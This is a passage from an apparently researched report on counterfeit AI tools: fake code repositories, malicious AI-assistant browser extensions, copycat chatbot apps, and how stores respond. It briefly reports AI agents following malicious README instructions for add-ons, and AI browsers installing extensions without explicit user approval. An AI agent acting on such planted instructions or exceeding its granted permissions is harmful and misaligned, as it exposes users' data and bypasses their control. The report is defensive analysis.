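The largest operation, which researchers call FakeGit, involved about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories from some 6,600 accounts (The Hacker News, 2026). About 800 of them posed as "skills" or connectors, add-ons that let AI agents use services such as Gmail and WhatsApp. An agent that installs its own add-ons can follow the instructions in a README, so these pages could trick agents as well as people. About 200 of the repositories recorded more than 14 million downloads in total, an average of about 70,000 each. That total is hard to interpret because automated scripts can also download files.

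### Hugging Face and npm

Hugging Face is a site where developers publish AI models, so for many new models it is a more natural place to look than GitHub. In April 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a tool that finds and removes personal information in text. By early May, a copy from an account called Open-OSS was the top trending repository on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the copy's description was almost word for word OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's real documentation, but told users to run a small script. The script ran harmless code that imitated model training, then called a function that was named like a check for damaged files but downloaded an infostealer for Windows.

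The copy collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, numbers that HiddenLayer considers almost certainly fake. Of the 667 accounts, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate the number of victims, but it did get the fake to the top of a list that real people read.

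Some of those accounts also followed another user, who had uploaded six malicious repositories on 24 April, including one called DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Fakes of the same model were therefore on both GitHub and Hugging Face on the day of the preview. They contained different loaders, and there is no sign that the same people made them, which suggests that at least two groups were waiting for this release.

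The evidence about package registries such as npm is thinner. HiddenLayer found that the server behind the fake Privacy Filter had also delivered a program that contacted a control server already tied to a lookalike npm package, which it calls a possible connection. Fake packages are dangerous because users can install one with a single command, often without seeing a page first. Zscaler notes that on the day of the Claude Code leak, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a genuine and widely used npm package, which stayed available for about three hours. Anyone who updated Claude Code through npm in that time could have been infected without visiting a fake page.

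### How quickly the hosts react

Code hosts seem to act quickly once someone reports a fake. GitHub removed the fake OpenClaw installers within eight hours of Huntress' report, and Hugging Face had removed the fake Privacy Filter by the day after HiddenLayer identified it. GitHub also removed the repositories that Malwarebytes flagged.

Most of the delay in removing fake repositories comes before anyone reports them. The first fake OpenClaw installers had been up for a week when Huntress heard of an infected customer. Netskope reported the later fake OpenClaw organisation to GitHub on 7 May, 59 days after it was created. Both firms found the fakes while investigating malware that had come from them, so people had already downloaded the files before anyone reported them.

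Removing repositories also does little to hinder the criminals. The day after GitHub took down "openclaw-installer", someone created a near copy under another account. GitHub blocked the first account behind the leaked Claude Code lure, but a second was still offering the malware on 7 April. FakeGit had almost as many accounts as repositories, so blocking one of its accounts would usually remove a single page. Arctic Wolf counted 292 repositories that one criminal had published since 26 June, imitating well-known brands, few of them connected with AI. GitHub had removed many, but 78 were still active when Arctic Wolf looked.

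Some criminals now keep the malware off GitHub. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* describes nine new accounts that published fake Windows versions of AI tools such as FLUX, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 within two hours on 30 November 2026. The repositories had bought stars but contained no real code. Their READMEs linked to outside pages that offered a command to paste or a password-protected archive, so GitHub had no malicious file to scan. The repositories in Arctic Wolf's report worked in a similar way. The outside server built a new archive about every 60 seconds, so almost every victim received a file with a previously unseen fingerprint.

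GitHub could look for these pages without waiting for a report, but a product's name is not enough to identify them. Blocking every repository that matched Trend Micro's keywords after the Claude Code leak would have removed 102 others to stop the two confirmed ones. A combination of signs would work better. Trend Micro recommends suspicion of large archives in new repositories with little history, and GitHub can see all of that as soon as someone uploads a file. It could hold such downloads for a day while someone checks them, but this would inconvenience volunteers who prepare honest versions of new models and would not address links to outside pages.

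Criminals would also adapt. The accounts behind the first fake OpenClaw installers were about five months old when criminals used them. Help Net Security's *GitHub-hosted malware campaign uses split payload to evade detection* describes another fake OpenClaw repository with a detailed README, a companion website and several listed contributors. That repository would have passed most of the checks that exposed the fake DeepSeek V4.

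## Browser extensions that pose as AI assistants

Anyone can publish on GitHub without prior approval, but Google reviews every extension before it appears in the Chrome Web Store. Extensions are small programs that run inside the browser and add a feature, such as blocking ads or saving passwords. They suit AI products because an assistant in a sidebar can summarise a page or answer an email without the user having to copy anything. The assistant has to read the page or email to do this, so a malicious one can request the same access as a legitimate one.

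### What an extension can see and change

*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) describes how an extension divides its work between two kinds of script. A *content script* runs inside the web pages the user visits, where it can read and change text and interact with forms. A *service worker* runs in the background, where it can use more powerful browser functions and contact outside servers. A content script can therefore copy an email from the screen and pass it to the service worker, which sends it to whoever runs the extension. A strong password or a one-time code doesn't prevent this, because the user has already signed in.

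Developers must list the access an extension needs in a file called the *manifest*. Chrome shows users the requested access at installation, and the broadest request covers every website. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* warns that extensions with this access could collect browsing history, take data from banking sites and harvest passwords. But an honest tool that summarises any page needs the same access, and the permission doesn't show where the data will go.

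Google's current rules for extensions, called *Manifest V3*, mostly limit what an extension can run, not what it can read. Google announced the change in 2019 and scheduled the end of the older version for 2025. An extension may no longer run code fetched from a server or turn text into code while it is running. Google's *Troubleshooting Chrome Web Store violations* also forbids fetching complex commands as data and interpreting them. These rules are meant to let reviewers see everything the extension will run.

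Manifest V3 also shuts down idle service workers and pushes developers to declare rules for blocking or redirecting traffic in advance instead of inspecting each request as it passes. An extension can still read any page it has permission to read and send the text elsewhere.

### The Palo Alto Networks study

Seetharam and colleagues, who work for Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, collected 5,551 extensions released between 1 January and 15 September 2025 with AI-related words in the name or description. They checked the listings for warning signs such as a publisher with a bad record, a vague description, very few users or reviews that looked fake. They checked the code for signs such as deliberately scrambled sections or a way to fetch more code from elsewhere. They also ran the extensions and watched for behaviour such as contacting new or disreputable addresses, altering pages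 or sending out personal data. People then reviewed the candidates.

Researchers found 154 previously unreported malicious extensions, about 2.8% of the AI-themed extensions they examined. The true share may be higher, since some malicious extensions could have shown none of the signs the researchers looked for. They did not examine comparable extensions without AI words, so the figure can't show whether AI-themed extensions are more dangerous than others.

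Some of what Seetharam and colleagues found had little to do with AI. One extension in their search offered Pokémon mouse pointers and steered users towards an unwanted program. It was part of a campaign of 75 extensions, and a fake photo editor was part of another campaign of at least 68. The researchers do not say how many of these 143 are among the 154, but if nearly all of them are, the two campaigns account for most of the finding.

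The number of AI-themed malicious extensions is less clear. The researchers found 154 malicious extensions and added 187 that others had already exposed, for a total of 341. In the paper's summary, 29 of the 341 are AI-themed, but in a later passage all 29 are among the researchers' own 154. The list of AI-themed extensions has 30 entries, and 18 of them come from earlier disclosures, which leaves 12 that the researchers credit to themselves. If the list is right, they found AI-themed malware in about 0.2% of the extensions they collected.

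Ten of the 18 extensions come from an investigation into the hacking of a genuine extension made by Cyberhaven, a data-security company. Several of the ten are therefore probably real AI products that attackers took over in a supply chain compromise, rather than counterfeits.

### Assistants that do what they promise

Supersonic AI offered to write email replies and summaries for Gmail and Outlook users. When the user clicked "Generate reply", the extension sent the whole email thread to an outside server. It also sent messages the user had only opened, in order to summarise them. In the researchers' test, one of these contained a LinkedIn verification code, which could help a thief get into the account. The extension had 26 users and a five-star rating, which the researchers suspect came from fake reviews.

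The case against Supersonic is weaker than Seetharam and colleagues imply. An assistant that relies on an AI model on a remote server has to send the email there, and the server's address matched the product's name. They do not show that anyone misused an email. Sending every opened message to a little-known server is a serious privacy risk, but a careless developer might design an extension the same way.

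OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two extensions that copied a chat sidebar made by a company called AITOPIA. Both offered the same features as the original and asked to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". If the user agreed, the extensions copied whole conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, along with the address of every open tab, and sent them to the operators every 30 minutes. Those addresses can reveal searches and a company's internal systems, and may contain tokens that give access to an account. Removing one of the extensions opened a new tab offering the other.

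The first copy had more than 600,000 users and the second more than 300,000. Microsoft later detected activity from them in over 20,000 organisations. Some people had refused the data collection, but updates switched it back on. Microsoft also found that some AI browsers, which carry out tasks for the user, had downloaded the extensions without explicit approval.

Some of these 900,000 users must have declined the request or never opened either chatbot while the extension was running, but declining protected users only until the later updates.

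### Capturing what people type

An extension can replace the browser's default search engine, so that searches typed into the address bar go to a service the developer chooses. The genuine Perplexity extension does this. A fake called "Perplexity Search" did too, but sent each search to the operator's server first. The server captured the search and forwarded the browser to the real Perplexity, which answered as usual.

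Criminals captured search terms this way long before chatbots existed. Seetharam and colleagues argue that the method now yields more, because people ask AI systems longer and more personal questions than they type into search engines. That is plausible, but they did not compare the data that the two kinds of extension collected.

In June, Microsoft (2026) reported another fake, "Search for perplexity ai", which also made the operator's server the source of search suggestions. The browser therefore sent the server each character as the user typed it, before the user had decided to search. The extension then redirected the browser to a real search engine, using the advance rules that Manifest V3 had introduced as a safer way to handle traffic.

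The operators clearly meant to collect the data, because the server software they had left inside the extension recorded every request. Microsoft found no proof that they also stole passwords. Sophos found the extension at four of its customers and reports that the listing showed 10,000 users and an average of 4.7 stars from 67 reviews.

### Changing after approval

"DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant" is the study's clearest example of a *bait-and-switch update*, in which the operator publishes a harmless extension and adds malicious code later. It copied DeepSeek's logo and design, and it passed questions to the company's real service, so users got real answers. Versions 0.0.1 and 0.0.2 contained nothing malicious, but version 3.0.1 also contacted a server that 11 security products on VirusTotal flagged. About 350 people had installed the extension.

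The operators also rescrambled the extension's 8,000-line background script in the same update, so anyone comparing the versions would have seen changes everywhere, which hid the few that mattered. Google says significant code changes can lead to a closer review. This update should have qualified, but it still reached the store.

Other operators avoid the need for an update. *AiFrame*, Kahllon's investigation for the browser-security firm LayerX, describes a group of extensions that posed as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and general AI tools. Each filled the screen with a page from the operators' server, so that it looked like the extension's own window. The page could make the extension send back the text of whatever the user was reading, or start speech recognition and return the transcript. Fifteen of the extensions could also read email text in Gmail.

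The operators hosted the page on their own server, so they could change it at any time without giving Google a new version of the extension to review. A reviewer who read all the extension's code would have seen that it could pass on page text, but not what the server would later request. Manifest V3 stops extensions from running remote code as their own, but these extensions got much of the same flexibility by displaying a remote page and carrying out its requests.

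### Earning commission from a fake error

Some operators want commissions instead of data. The extension "Photoroom AI Photo Editor" borrowed the name of a genuine app but offered only minimal features. Once installed, it opened a tab with a false message that the user's version of Chrome did not support the extension, and a button below to download Opera GX, a genuine rival browser. The link contained a paid advertising tag, so the operator earned money from the browser's marketing budget for each installation.

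In this campaign of at least 68 extensions, the user ends up with an unwanted but legitimate browser, and the company that pays the commission bears most of the cost. Google's *Chrome Web Store policy updates* introduced a rule, enforced from June 2025, that allows affiliate links only when they directly benefit users. The fake photo editor breaks this rule, but the rule works only after someone notices what the extension does.

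### Why the install counts differ so much

The study's counts of 26 and about 350 users are tiny compared with those of the AITOPIA copies, partly because of the study's method. Seetharam and colleagues treated a low number of users as a warning sign and searched only among extensions released in the previous nine months, so they were likely to find small, new ones.

The AiFrame campaign suggests that most fakes attract few people. Kahllon reports 30 extensions and over 260,000 users, but lists 32 extensions with about 267,000 installations. Eight of the 32 account for 96% of the installations. Nineteen had fewer than 1,000 each, and one called "AI Message Generator" had 24. Publishing many copies gives the operators more chances that one will become popular, and some copies remain when Google removes others.

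Google may have helped the larger AITOPIA copy and several AiFrame extensions gain users by giving them the store's "Featured" badge, which was for extensions it considered high quality. According to OX Security, the badge moved a listing up in search results, and Google told users in the store that the extension followed recommended practices. Nobody has published when these extensions received the badge, so it is unclear how much of their popularity came before it.

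Fake AI assistants are only a small part of the problem with browser extensions. *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports 13.4 million installations of extensions that sent searches through their operators' servers. That is more than ten times the combined total for the AITOPIA copies and AiFrame.

### Names that come back

In 2023, Unit 42 described a website whose address began with "chatgptforchrome". It advertised a ChatGPT extension using text and video from a genuine one, but its "Add to Chrome" link led to a different extension, "AI ChatGPT", which contained scrambled code that took the victim's Facebook account details. In the 2025 study, the same address is part of another scheme, in which an extension called "Chat AI for Chrome" sent people's searches through it and on to Yahoo. The address was in malicious use more than two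 years after Unit 42 published it, although it may have changed hands in between.

The 2025 study also lists "AI ChatGPT", with the same 32-character identifier. Because the identifier derives from the publisher's cryptographic key, this is the same extension. Seetharam and colleagues credit the discovery to their own work, but Unit 42 had exposed the extension in April 2023, so it can't have been a new release in 2025. Seetharam and Nabeel had both supplied data for the 2023 report. The 2025 entry may come from their older records, and it doesn't prove that the extension stayed in the store for two years.

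The evidence of persistence is firmer for AiFrame. Google removed one AiFrame extension, "Gemini AI Sidebar", on 6 February 2025. On 20 February the operators uploaded an identical copy as "AI Sidebar", with a new identifier, and it reached 50,000 installations.

The AiFrame attacks continued after Kahllon exposed the campaign in February 2026. SC Media's *‘AiFrame’ browser attacks continue with fake authenticator, converter extensions* reports that DomainTools later linked seven more listings to the group, with 134,000 installations in total. One was an extension from Kahllon's list under a new name. Another, "AI Chat to PDF", covered the user's Gemini conversation with a false demand for payment and catalogued the user's chats.

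The group was also moving beyond AI, with an image converter and an app for two-factor login codes. The login app had 50,000 installations and did nothing clearly malicious, but it asked for excessive access and contained an unused component that could later relay data to the operators. If they were planning to make the app malicious through an update, they already had many users to target.

### How the Chrome Web Store responds

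Google reviews extensions using both automated checks and human reviewers. Most reviews take a few days, though some take weeks. New developers, new extensions and requests for dangerous permissions can lead to closer review. Google also rechecks published extensions periodically and after user complaints.

Google's response depends on how serious it considers the violation. For a minor one, it does not notify users but emails the developer, who typically has 7 to 30 days to fix the problem. For a more serious one, it removes the listing at once, but the extension keeps working for people who already have it. If the developer does not resolve the problem within several weeks, Chrome disables those copies and notifies the users, who can turn them back on. Only malware and other extreme violations lead Chrome to disable every installed copy and prevent users from restoring it.

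Malwarebytes' *Fake Perplexity Chrome extension spies on your searches* (2026) warned that people who had installed the fake Perplexity extension reported by Microsoft were still at risk after Google took it down. That would be true after an ordinary removal, but not if Google had classed the extension as malware and Chrome had disabled it. Google has not said publicly whether it classed the extension as malware.

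The known removal times are patchy:

| Extension | Users or installations | Time in the store |
|---|---|---|
| Manus AI, from the same campaign as the fake DeepSeek assistant | Not published | About three months, March to June 2025 |
| Supersonic AI | 26 | Still available when Seetharam and colleagues wrote |
| Two AITOPIA copies | Over 900,000 | Still available one day after OX Security reported them on 29 December 2025, gone by 27 January 2026 |
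| Later AiFrame group | 134,000 | All seven still available on the day DomainTools published |
| "Search for perplexity ai" | 10,000 | Gone by 29 June 2026, date of Microsoft's report to Google not published |

Google took between one day and four weeks to remove the AITOPIA copies, based on the end date given in *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. By comparison, GitHub removed the fake OpenClaw installers within hours. The Daily Star's *260k users exposed as fake Chrome extensions steal data* reports that several of the original AiFrame extensions were still available, with tens of thousands of installations, after LayerX published its findings.

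Reviewers also faced a surge of new extensions in 2026. In April, Benz (2026), in *PSA*, apologised to developers for the resulting delays. In August, Bay (2026), in *Chrome Web Store updates*, reported that review times were back to normal and announced several changes, including a default limit of two extensions for new publishers. That limit would be a minor obstacle for a group like AiFrame. Kahllon lists nearly as many email addresses as extensions, which suggests that the operators already spread their work over many accounts.

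Google is also ending the "Featured" badge. Bay says higher standards across the store have made it less meaningful, and does not mention the malicious extensions that carried it. Removing a misleading badge is sensible, but Bay wants users to rely on star ratings instead, which can also mislead people. Google does not check that ratings and reviews are authentic, according to its *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews*, and the fake Perplexity extension had 4.7 stars. Ratings will now give more weight to recent reviews, which should expose a bait-and-switch update sooner if users notice it, but will also help criminals who buy new positive reviews.

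Google has also tightened its data rules. Walton (2026), in *Chrome Web Store policy updates*, announced that from 1 August extensions may collect only data strictly necessary for their stated purpose. Developers must also tell users if they change how they handle data. The people behind the AITOPIA copies lied about what they collected and would probably lie again. The rules may work better against borderline products such as Supersonic AI, because a reviewer no longer has to prove theft to reject an assistant that collects more email than it needs.

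Google could make it harder for removed extensions to return under new listings by comparing each submission with those it has already removed. That should have caught "AI Sidebar", whose code was identical to that of an extension removed two weeks earlier. In the later AiFrame group, several developers' email addresses contained the name of the campaign's old server, which a simple search could also find. Criminals can change their code and email addresses, but they would have to do so for every new listing.

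## Counterfeit mobile apps and how the app stores respond

Apple and Google check phone apps before publishing them, and Google does the same for browser extensions. Many of the counterfeit AI apps that get past these checks contain no malware and make money by charging for something the real company gives away.

### Malware, subscription traps and lawful apps

News stories tend to group very different apps together as "fake ChatGPT apps". Some carry malware. Zimperium, a mobile-security firm, describes Android apps that pose as ChatGPT, steal passwords and other data, and keep themselves running on the phone. The Android app that Cyble found in 2023 was also malware, and secretly signed its victims up to a premium text-message service.

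Other apps do answer questions, but their developers trick people into paying far too much. Security firms call these apps *fleeceware*. A typical one offers a free trial or a few free questions, then pushes the user towards a subscription. The developer is counting on people who forget to cancel or don't compare prices.

Many third-party AI apps are lawful. OpenAI and its competitors sell access to their models through an *API*, a connection that lets an outside developer's program send a question to the model and receive the answer. The developer can charge users for the app, and this is not deceptive as long as the developer does not pretend to be the AI company.

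Fleeceware is hard to tell from a lawful app because the two can be technically identical. Both may pass questions to the same model, and both developers need income because each question costs them money. The apps differ in their names, claims and billing, which users have to judge for themselves. A high price is weak evidence of fleeceware, since an app with special features for lawyers may be worth more than a general chatbot.

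The permissions an app requests are a better clue to malware. A chatbot has no obvious reason to read text messages, but many legitimate AI apps ask for the microphone or photo library, so a malicious app can do the same without looking suspicious. A tool that answers questions as expected can still be malicious, as the fake DeepSeek browser extension showed.

The most reliable way to check that an app is genuine is to follow the store link on the AI company's website. This works less well when the company has no app for that phone or country, because people who search the store will find only other developers' apps.

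### The chatbots of 2023

The first wave of chatbot fleeceware appeared before OpenAI released its own phone app in May 2023. Sophos' *FleeceGPT mobile apps target AI curious to rake in cash* describes how one of the firm's researchers, Andrew Brandt, noticed an advertisement for an Android program called "Chat GBT" in a mobile news app. The program's Google Play page had a logo resembling OpenAI's. The developers called it an alternative to ChatGPT but also claimed to have trained a model with that name. The app was full of advertisements and locked after three uses unless the user paid. Google had removed the page by the time Sophos published a picture of it.

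Sophos found five such apps. According to CybersecAsia's *Beware of ChatGPT and imitation generative AI apps on official app stores*, they charged from $10 a month to $70 a year, except for the iPhone version of "Chat GBT", called Ask AI Assistant, which charged $6 a week after a three-day trial, or $312 a year. OpenAI's own paid version cost $240 a year at the time, and its basic version was free. The developers also inflated their apps' ratings with fake reviews and by pestering people to rate the apps before using them.

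Ask AI Assistant earned its developers $10,000 in March 2023. If that is what customers paid, it equals about 1,700 weekly charges, or about 400 people subscribed all month. The income was modest, and each customer's loss was small compared with an emptied cryptocurrency wallet. But the developers needed no stolen data and took payment through the store's own billing system.

### The copies of Sora

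In autumn 2025 OpenAI launched a phone app for Sora, its video generator, but only for people in the United States and Canada who had an iPhone and an invitation code. Copies soon appeared in both Apple's and Google's stores, as BGR's *Beware Of Sora 2 App Clones Out In The Wild* reports, and one reached ninth place in the App Store's photo and video chart.

The Apple news site 9to5Mac looked at several of these copies. One used OpenAI's logo in its icon, and another mentioned Google's competing video model, Veo 3, in its subtitle. All of them sold in-app purchases, some of which were expensive weekly subscriptions. 9to5Mac points out that people outside the two launch countries could easily have mistaken a copy for the real app, since many did not know that OpenAI had not released it where they lived. Android users could be misled in the same way, because no Android version existed and any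 app on Google Play that claimed to be OpenAI's Sora was fake.

A chart position shows that an app was popular compared with others in its category that week, but not how many people installed it or paid. It is also unclear what the copies did for customers. Some may have been ordinary video tools that used somebody else's model.

Within days, all the copies that 9to5Mac had spotted in the App Store had either gone or returned to their original names. The return to original names means that some developers already had an app in the store and renamed it when Sora became famous. This resembles a bait-and-switch update, except that the developers changed the app's name rather than its code. They did not have to build anything, which explains how copies could appear so quickly.

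### What Apple's and Google's rules forbid

Apple already had rules against copying when the Sora copies appeared, and it added another in November 2025. 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines to crack down on copycat apps* lists the new rule as one of nine changes made the same day. MacStories' *Apple Beefed Up Its Rule Against Copycat Apps* traces the problem back to games, including copies of Wordle, Palworld and Cuphead, so the Sora copies may have hastened the change but can't have been the only reason.

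Several rules in Apple's *App Review Guidelines* could apply to a counterfeit AI app. Some also cover apps distributed outside the App Store, which Apple allows in the European Union and Japan after a more limited check called notarization.

| Guideline | What it forbids | Applies outside the App Store |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | Making minor changes to another app's name or design and passing it off as one's own | No |
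| 4.1(b) | Impersonating another app or service | Yes |
| 4.1(c), added in November 2025 | Using another developer's icon, brand or product name in an app's name or icon without that developer's approval | No |
| 2.3.7 | Filling an app's name, keywords or other listing text with trademarks or the names of popular apps to game the system | Yes |
| 2.3.1(a) | Hidden features and misleading marketing | Yes |
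| 4.2 | Apps that are little more than a repackaged website | No |

The new rule, 4.1(c), is easier for reviewers to apply than 4.1(a) or 4.1(b), which require them to judge whether an app is passing itself off as something else. An app breaks the new rule if its name or icon contains somebody else's brand and the owner has not agreed. An app called "Sora 2 Video Generator" would fail even if its description were honest.

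Rule 4.1(c) covers only an app's name and icon. To catch the copy that mentioned Veo 3 in its subtitle, reviewers would have to use 2.3.7, under which subtitles should not refer to other apps. A misspelling such as "Chat GBT" is not literally another developer's product name, so a reviewer might have to rely on the rule against impersonation. Ask AI Assistant did not use another company's brand. Its main problem was its price, and none of the rules in the table would clearly have kept it out.

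Stricter rules also catch honest developers. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Repeated Rejections Under Guideline 4.1 “Copycats”*, the maker of a Russian-language games app complains that reviewers kept sending the same general message through several rebuilds of the app, without naming the element they objected to. This is one side of a dispute, and the reviewers may have been right. App stores can easily see that two names match, but they often can't tell who has the right to use them. Another thread, *Repeated Guideline 4.1(a) rejection for my own game title*, concerns a developer who publishes under a trade name on Google Play but under a personal name with Apple. A reply suggests sending Apple proof of ownership, such as the Google Play listing, the original publication date and the history of the source code.

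Google Play's impersonation policy bars apps whose title, icon or description could mislead people into thinking the app is connected with another company. "Chat GBT", which imitated OpenAI's logo, plainly broke this policy, but it was in the store long enough for its developers to advertise it. The policy depends on whether users could be misled, so it leaves more to the reviewer's judgement than Apple's rule about names and icons.

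### Whether the rules work

A case from late 2026 shows that Apple's review still misses fake apps. *Apple Pulls 19 Fake Meta Ads Manager Apps* (Hale, 2026) reports that Apple removed 19 imitations of the program businesses use to run advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Two of them had appeared as the top advertisement in App Store searches. Apple sells those advertising positions, so it had another chance to notice the fakes. They were in the store about a year after Apple banned the use of other developers' product names. The apps were not AI products, but criminals have also used the names of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to get into advertisers' accounts.

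The other case did involve AI. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026) describes a network of apps that hid tools for making sexually abusive fake images behind ordinary features. Apple removed 19 of them after an investigation exposed the network. The apps were not counterfeits of a known product, but their developers showed reviewers something different from what customers got, which Guideline 2.3.1(a) forbids. Developers of a fake chatbot could use the same method to make it look harmless during review, much as criminals use cloaking to get malicious ads approved.

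In both cases Apple acted after outsiders had drawn attention to the apps. Its reviewers may still catch many counterfeits, but the apps they reject never become public, so nobody outside Apple can work out what share gets through.

### Lookalikes in the stores for custom chatbots

Researchers have measured copying more systematically in the stores for custom chatbots. *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (Xie, Hou and colleagues, 2024) covers 785,129 chatbots collected from six such stores, most of them from OpenAI's GPT Store. A custom chatbot is mainly a set of written instructions for an existing model, so people can make one without knowing how to program. The stores also allow two chatbots to have the same name.

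The researchers took the 1,000 most popular chatbots, generated variations of their names using 14 rules, such as adding a word, changing the punctuation or rearranging the parts, and searched for chatbots with those names. They also compared descriptions and instructions to find clones. Across all six stores, they counted 3,509 chatbots with squatting names and 9,575 clones.

Many of the matches in these counts are coincidental. "Prompt Engineer" had the most exact duplicates, with 214, followed by "Translator", with 154. Few people who name a chatbot "Translator" are trying to impersonate anyone. When Xie and colleagues removed the very common names by hand, the number of original chatbots fell from 1,000 to 654 and the number of squatters from more than 5,000 to 2,871.

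The researchers inspected a sample of 347 squatting chatbots by hand and found that 65 of them (18.7%) broke the stores' rules. About 57 of those steered users towards sexual, violent or illegal content, seven encouraged people to break the rules, and one linked to an unknown website, which raised a suspicion of phishing. These results are much milder than the paper's summary, which calls the 18.7% malicious and mentions phishing and malware. The breakdown doesn't include any malware. In a sample of 370 clones, 18 broke the rules, three of them by promising users a high win rate from an automated scheme.

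Xie and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary phone apps that found more than 10,000 apps squatting on the names of Google Play's top 500 and classed over half of them as malicious. The difference is not surprising, because a phone app runs its own code on the device, while a custom chatbot runs on the AI company's servers and can do little to a user's phone directly. A chatbot can do serious harm mainly by sending the user elsewhere, which only one in the sample may have been doing. Two years later, the fake "Plus 5.6" model sent people to an outside page that delivered malware.

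The usage figures are also hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues treat the busiest "squatting" chatbot's nearly 13 million conversations as a sign of how many people copies can reach, but a chatbot that popular may well be the original that others copied. Most squatters (2,835 of 3,509) had 1,000 conversations or fewer.

Add-ons for AI programs have the same problem with names. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examines packages that connect AI models to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers often add "mcp" or "mcp-server" to a tool's name. The study found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in these additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages came from different developers. Most of these packages may be harmless, but a criminal can make a counterfeit that looks as official as a well-known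 package by using the same name with the other ending.

### Apps from outside the stores

Android also lets people install apps from websites and other sources, known as *sideloading*. This is well suited to spreading malware because no store reviews the app first. Zimperium reports that criminals promoted the fake ChatGPT apps through unofficial channels. In another campaign, it found fake websites for AI tools that offered trojanized apps, which contain hidden malware, and these gave the attackers remote control of the device. Zimperium doesn't say how many victims either campaign had.

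The Chinese websites selling access to ChatGPT that Unit 42 examined in 2024 are harder to classify. They ran a *proxy*, a service that passes messages between the user and a site the user can't reach directly. They also offered Android, iPhone and PC apps called "ChatGPT Pro", with a copy of OpenAI's logo. Unit 42 lists 14 web addresses, though its text says 13, and all shared one internet address in Hong Kong.

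The service looks like fleeceware or an unauthorised reseller, because customers got the access they paid for. The Android app's requests for sensitive data suggest something worse, but Unit 42 does not list the permissions or show that the operators took anything, and it classes the app as potentially unwanted rather than as malware. Even if the app itself was harmless, the operators could read every question that passed through their servers.

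### How Android developer verification works

Google's main response to malicious sideloaded apps is to require developers to prove their identity and register each app with Google. Android phones then check the registration when somebody installs the app. Google says on its help page, *Android developer verification timeline*, that it wants to remove the "cover of anonymity" from criminals. The rule applies to *certified* devices, which come with Google's services. By the count of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

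Google opened registration to all developers in March 2026. It planned at the time to require registration for every app on certified devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from 30 September. By June it had narrowed the first phase to seven stores, including its own and those of Samsung and Xiaomi, according to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026). The rule took effect in the four countries on schedule.

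Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the worldwide rollout will start in January 2027 with the same seven stores and extend to all other sources over several months. Sideloaded apps therefore come last, although Google is most worried about them. Until then, people will apparently be able to install a fake ChatGPT app from a website much as before.

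People will still be able to install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow. The user switches on an option in the phone's developer settings, confirms their identity, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). The phone then allows unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Google designed the delay to thwart scammers who pressure people into installing something immediately, for example during a phone call.

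People who install apps from a computer using ADB, a command-line tool for programmers, don't have to wait. Criminals could exploit this exemption, since they already persuade people to paste commands into their computers. But the victim would also have to connect the phone and change its settings, so this route seems less likely than the ones criminals use now.

### The case for verification and the objections

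Forsythe (2026), who manages Android app safety at Google, presents the company's case in *Android developer verification*. His main evidence is an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. He doesn't say whether this compares numbers of apps, installations or rates, which makes a big difference to what the figure means. "Sideloaded sources" also covers everything from F-Droid to criminals' websites. Still, a gap that large is unlikely to come from the method alone, and it fits what Zimperium describes.

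The figure shows where the malware is, but not that identity checks will reduce it. Google Play has less malware partly because Google reviews its apps, and verification doesn't add a review for apps from elsewhere. Verification is meant to make it harder for developers Google has caught to return under another name. That would help against groups like the one behind the AiFrame browser extensions, which uploaded the same code again two weeks after Google removed it. But the Estonian company that advertised a fake ChatGPT browser had passed Google's identity check for advertisers, and criminals can also use stolen documents or pay somebody else to register.

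Independent developers have organised a campaign called Keep Android Open. They object to paying Google a fee, accepting its terms, handing over government identification, proving they hold the private key that signs their apps, and listing the identifiers of all current and future apps. They argue that people bought Android phones because they could run any software they liked, and that nobody should need Google's approval to share an app with friends. The campaign quotes F-Droid, which calls the change an "existential threat".

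Google has met some of these objections. Students and hobbyists can open a limited account without a fee or government identification, and in November Google raised the limit on how many devices they can share an app with from 20 to 50. It has also published a guide to registering apps from open-source catalogues. Pogorelec reports that registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installations worldwide, so most users will notice no change.

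The campaign goes too far when it warns that Google will block every unregistered app with "no opt-out", because the advanced flow is an opt-out, if a slow one. Its complaint about power is stronger, because Google runs the largest Android store and will soon decide which developers can easily reach users through competing ones. A developer with good reason to stay anonymous, such as someone who makes an app for dissidents, will be able to reach only 50 devices unless users go through the advanced flow. In a poll of Android Authority's readers, 82% called the advanced flow overkill or said that it made Android less open. Readers of a site for Android enthusiasts are more likely than most people to sideload apps, so the result is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

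Once Google extends developer verification to sideloaded apps, it should be harder for criminals to spread malware through fake ChatGPT apps on websites. Verification will do almost nothing about fleeceware or apps like the Sora copies, whose developers can register like anyone else, because Google checks who they are, not what they charge or whose name they use. It will also do little for the people the Chinese proxy sites targeted, since many phones in China do not come with Google's services and so fall outside the rule.

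## What a digital signature proves

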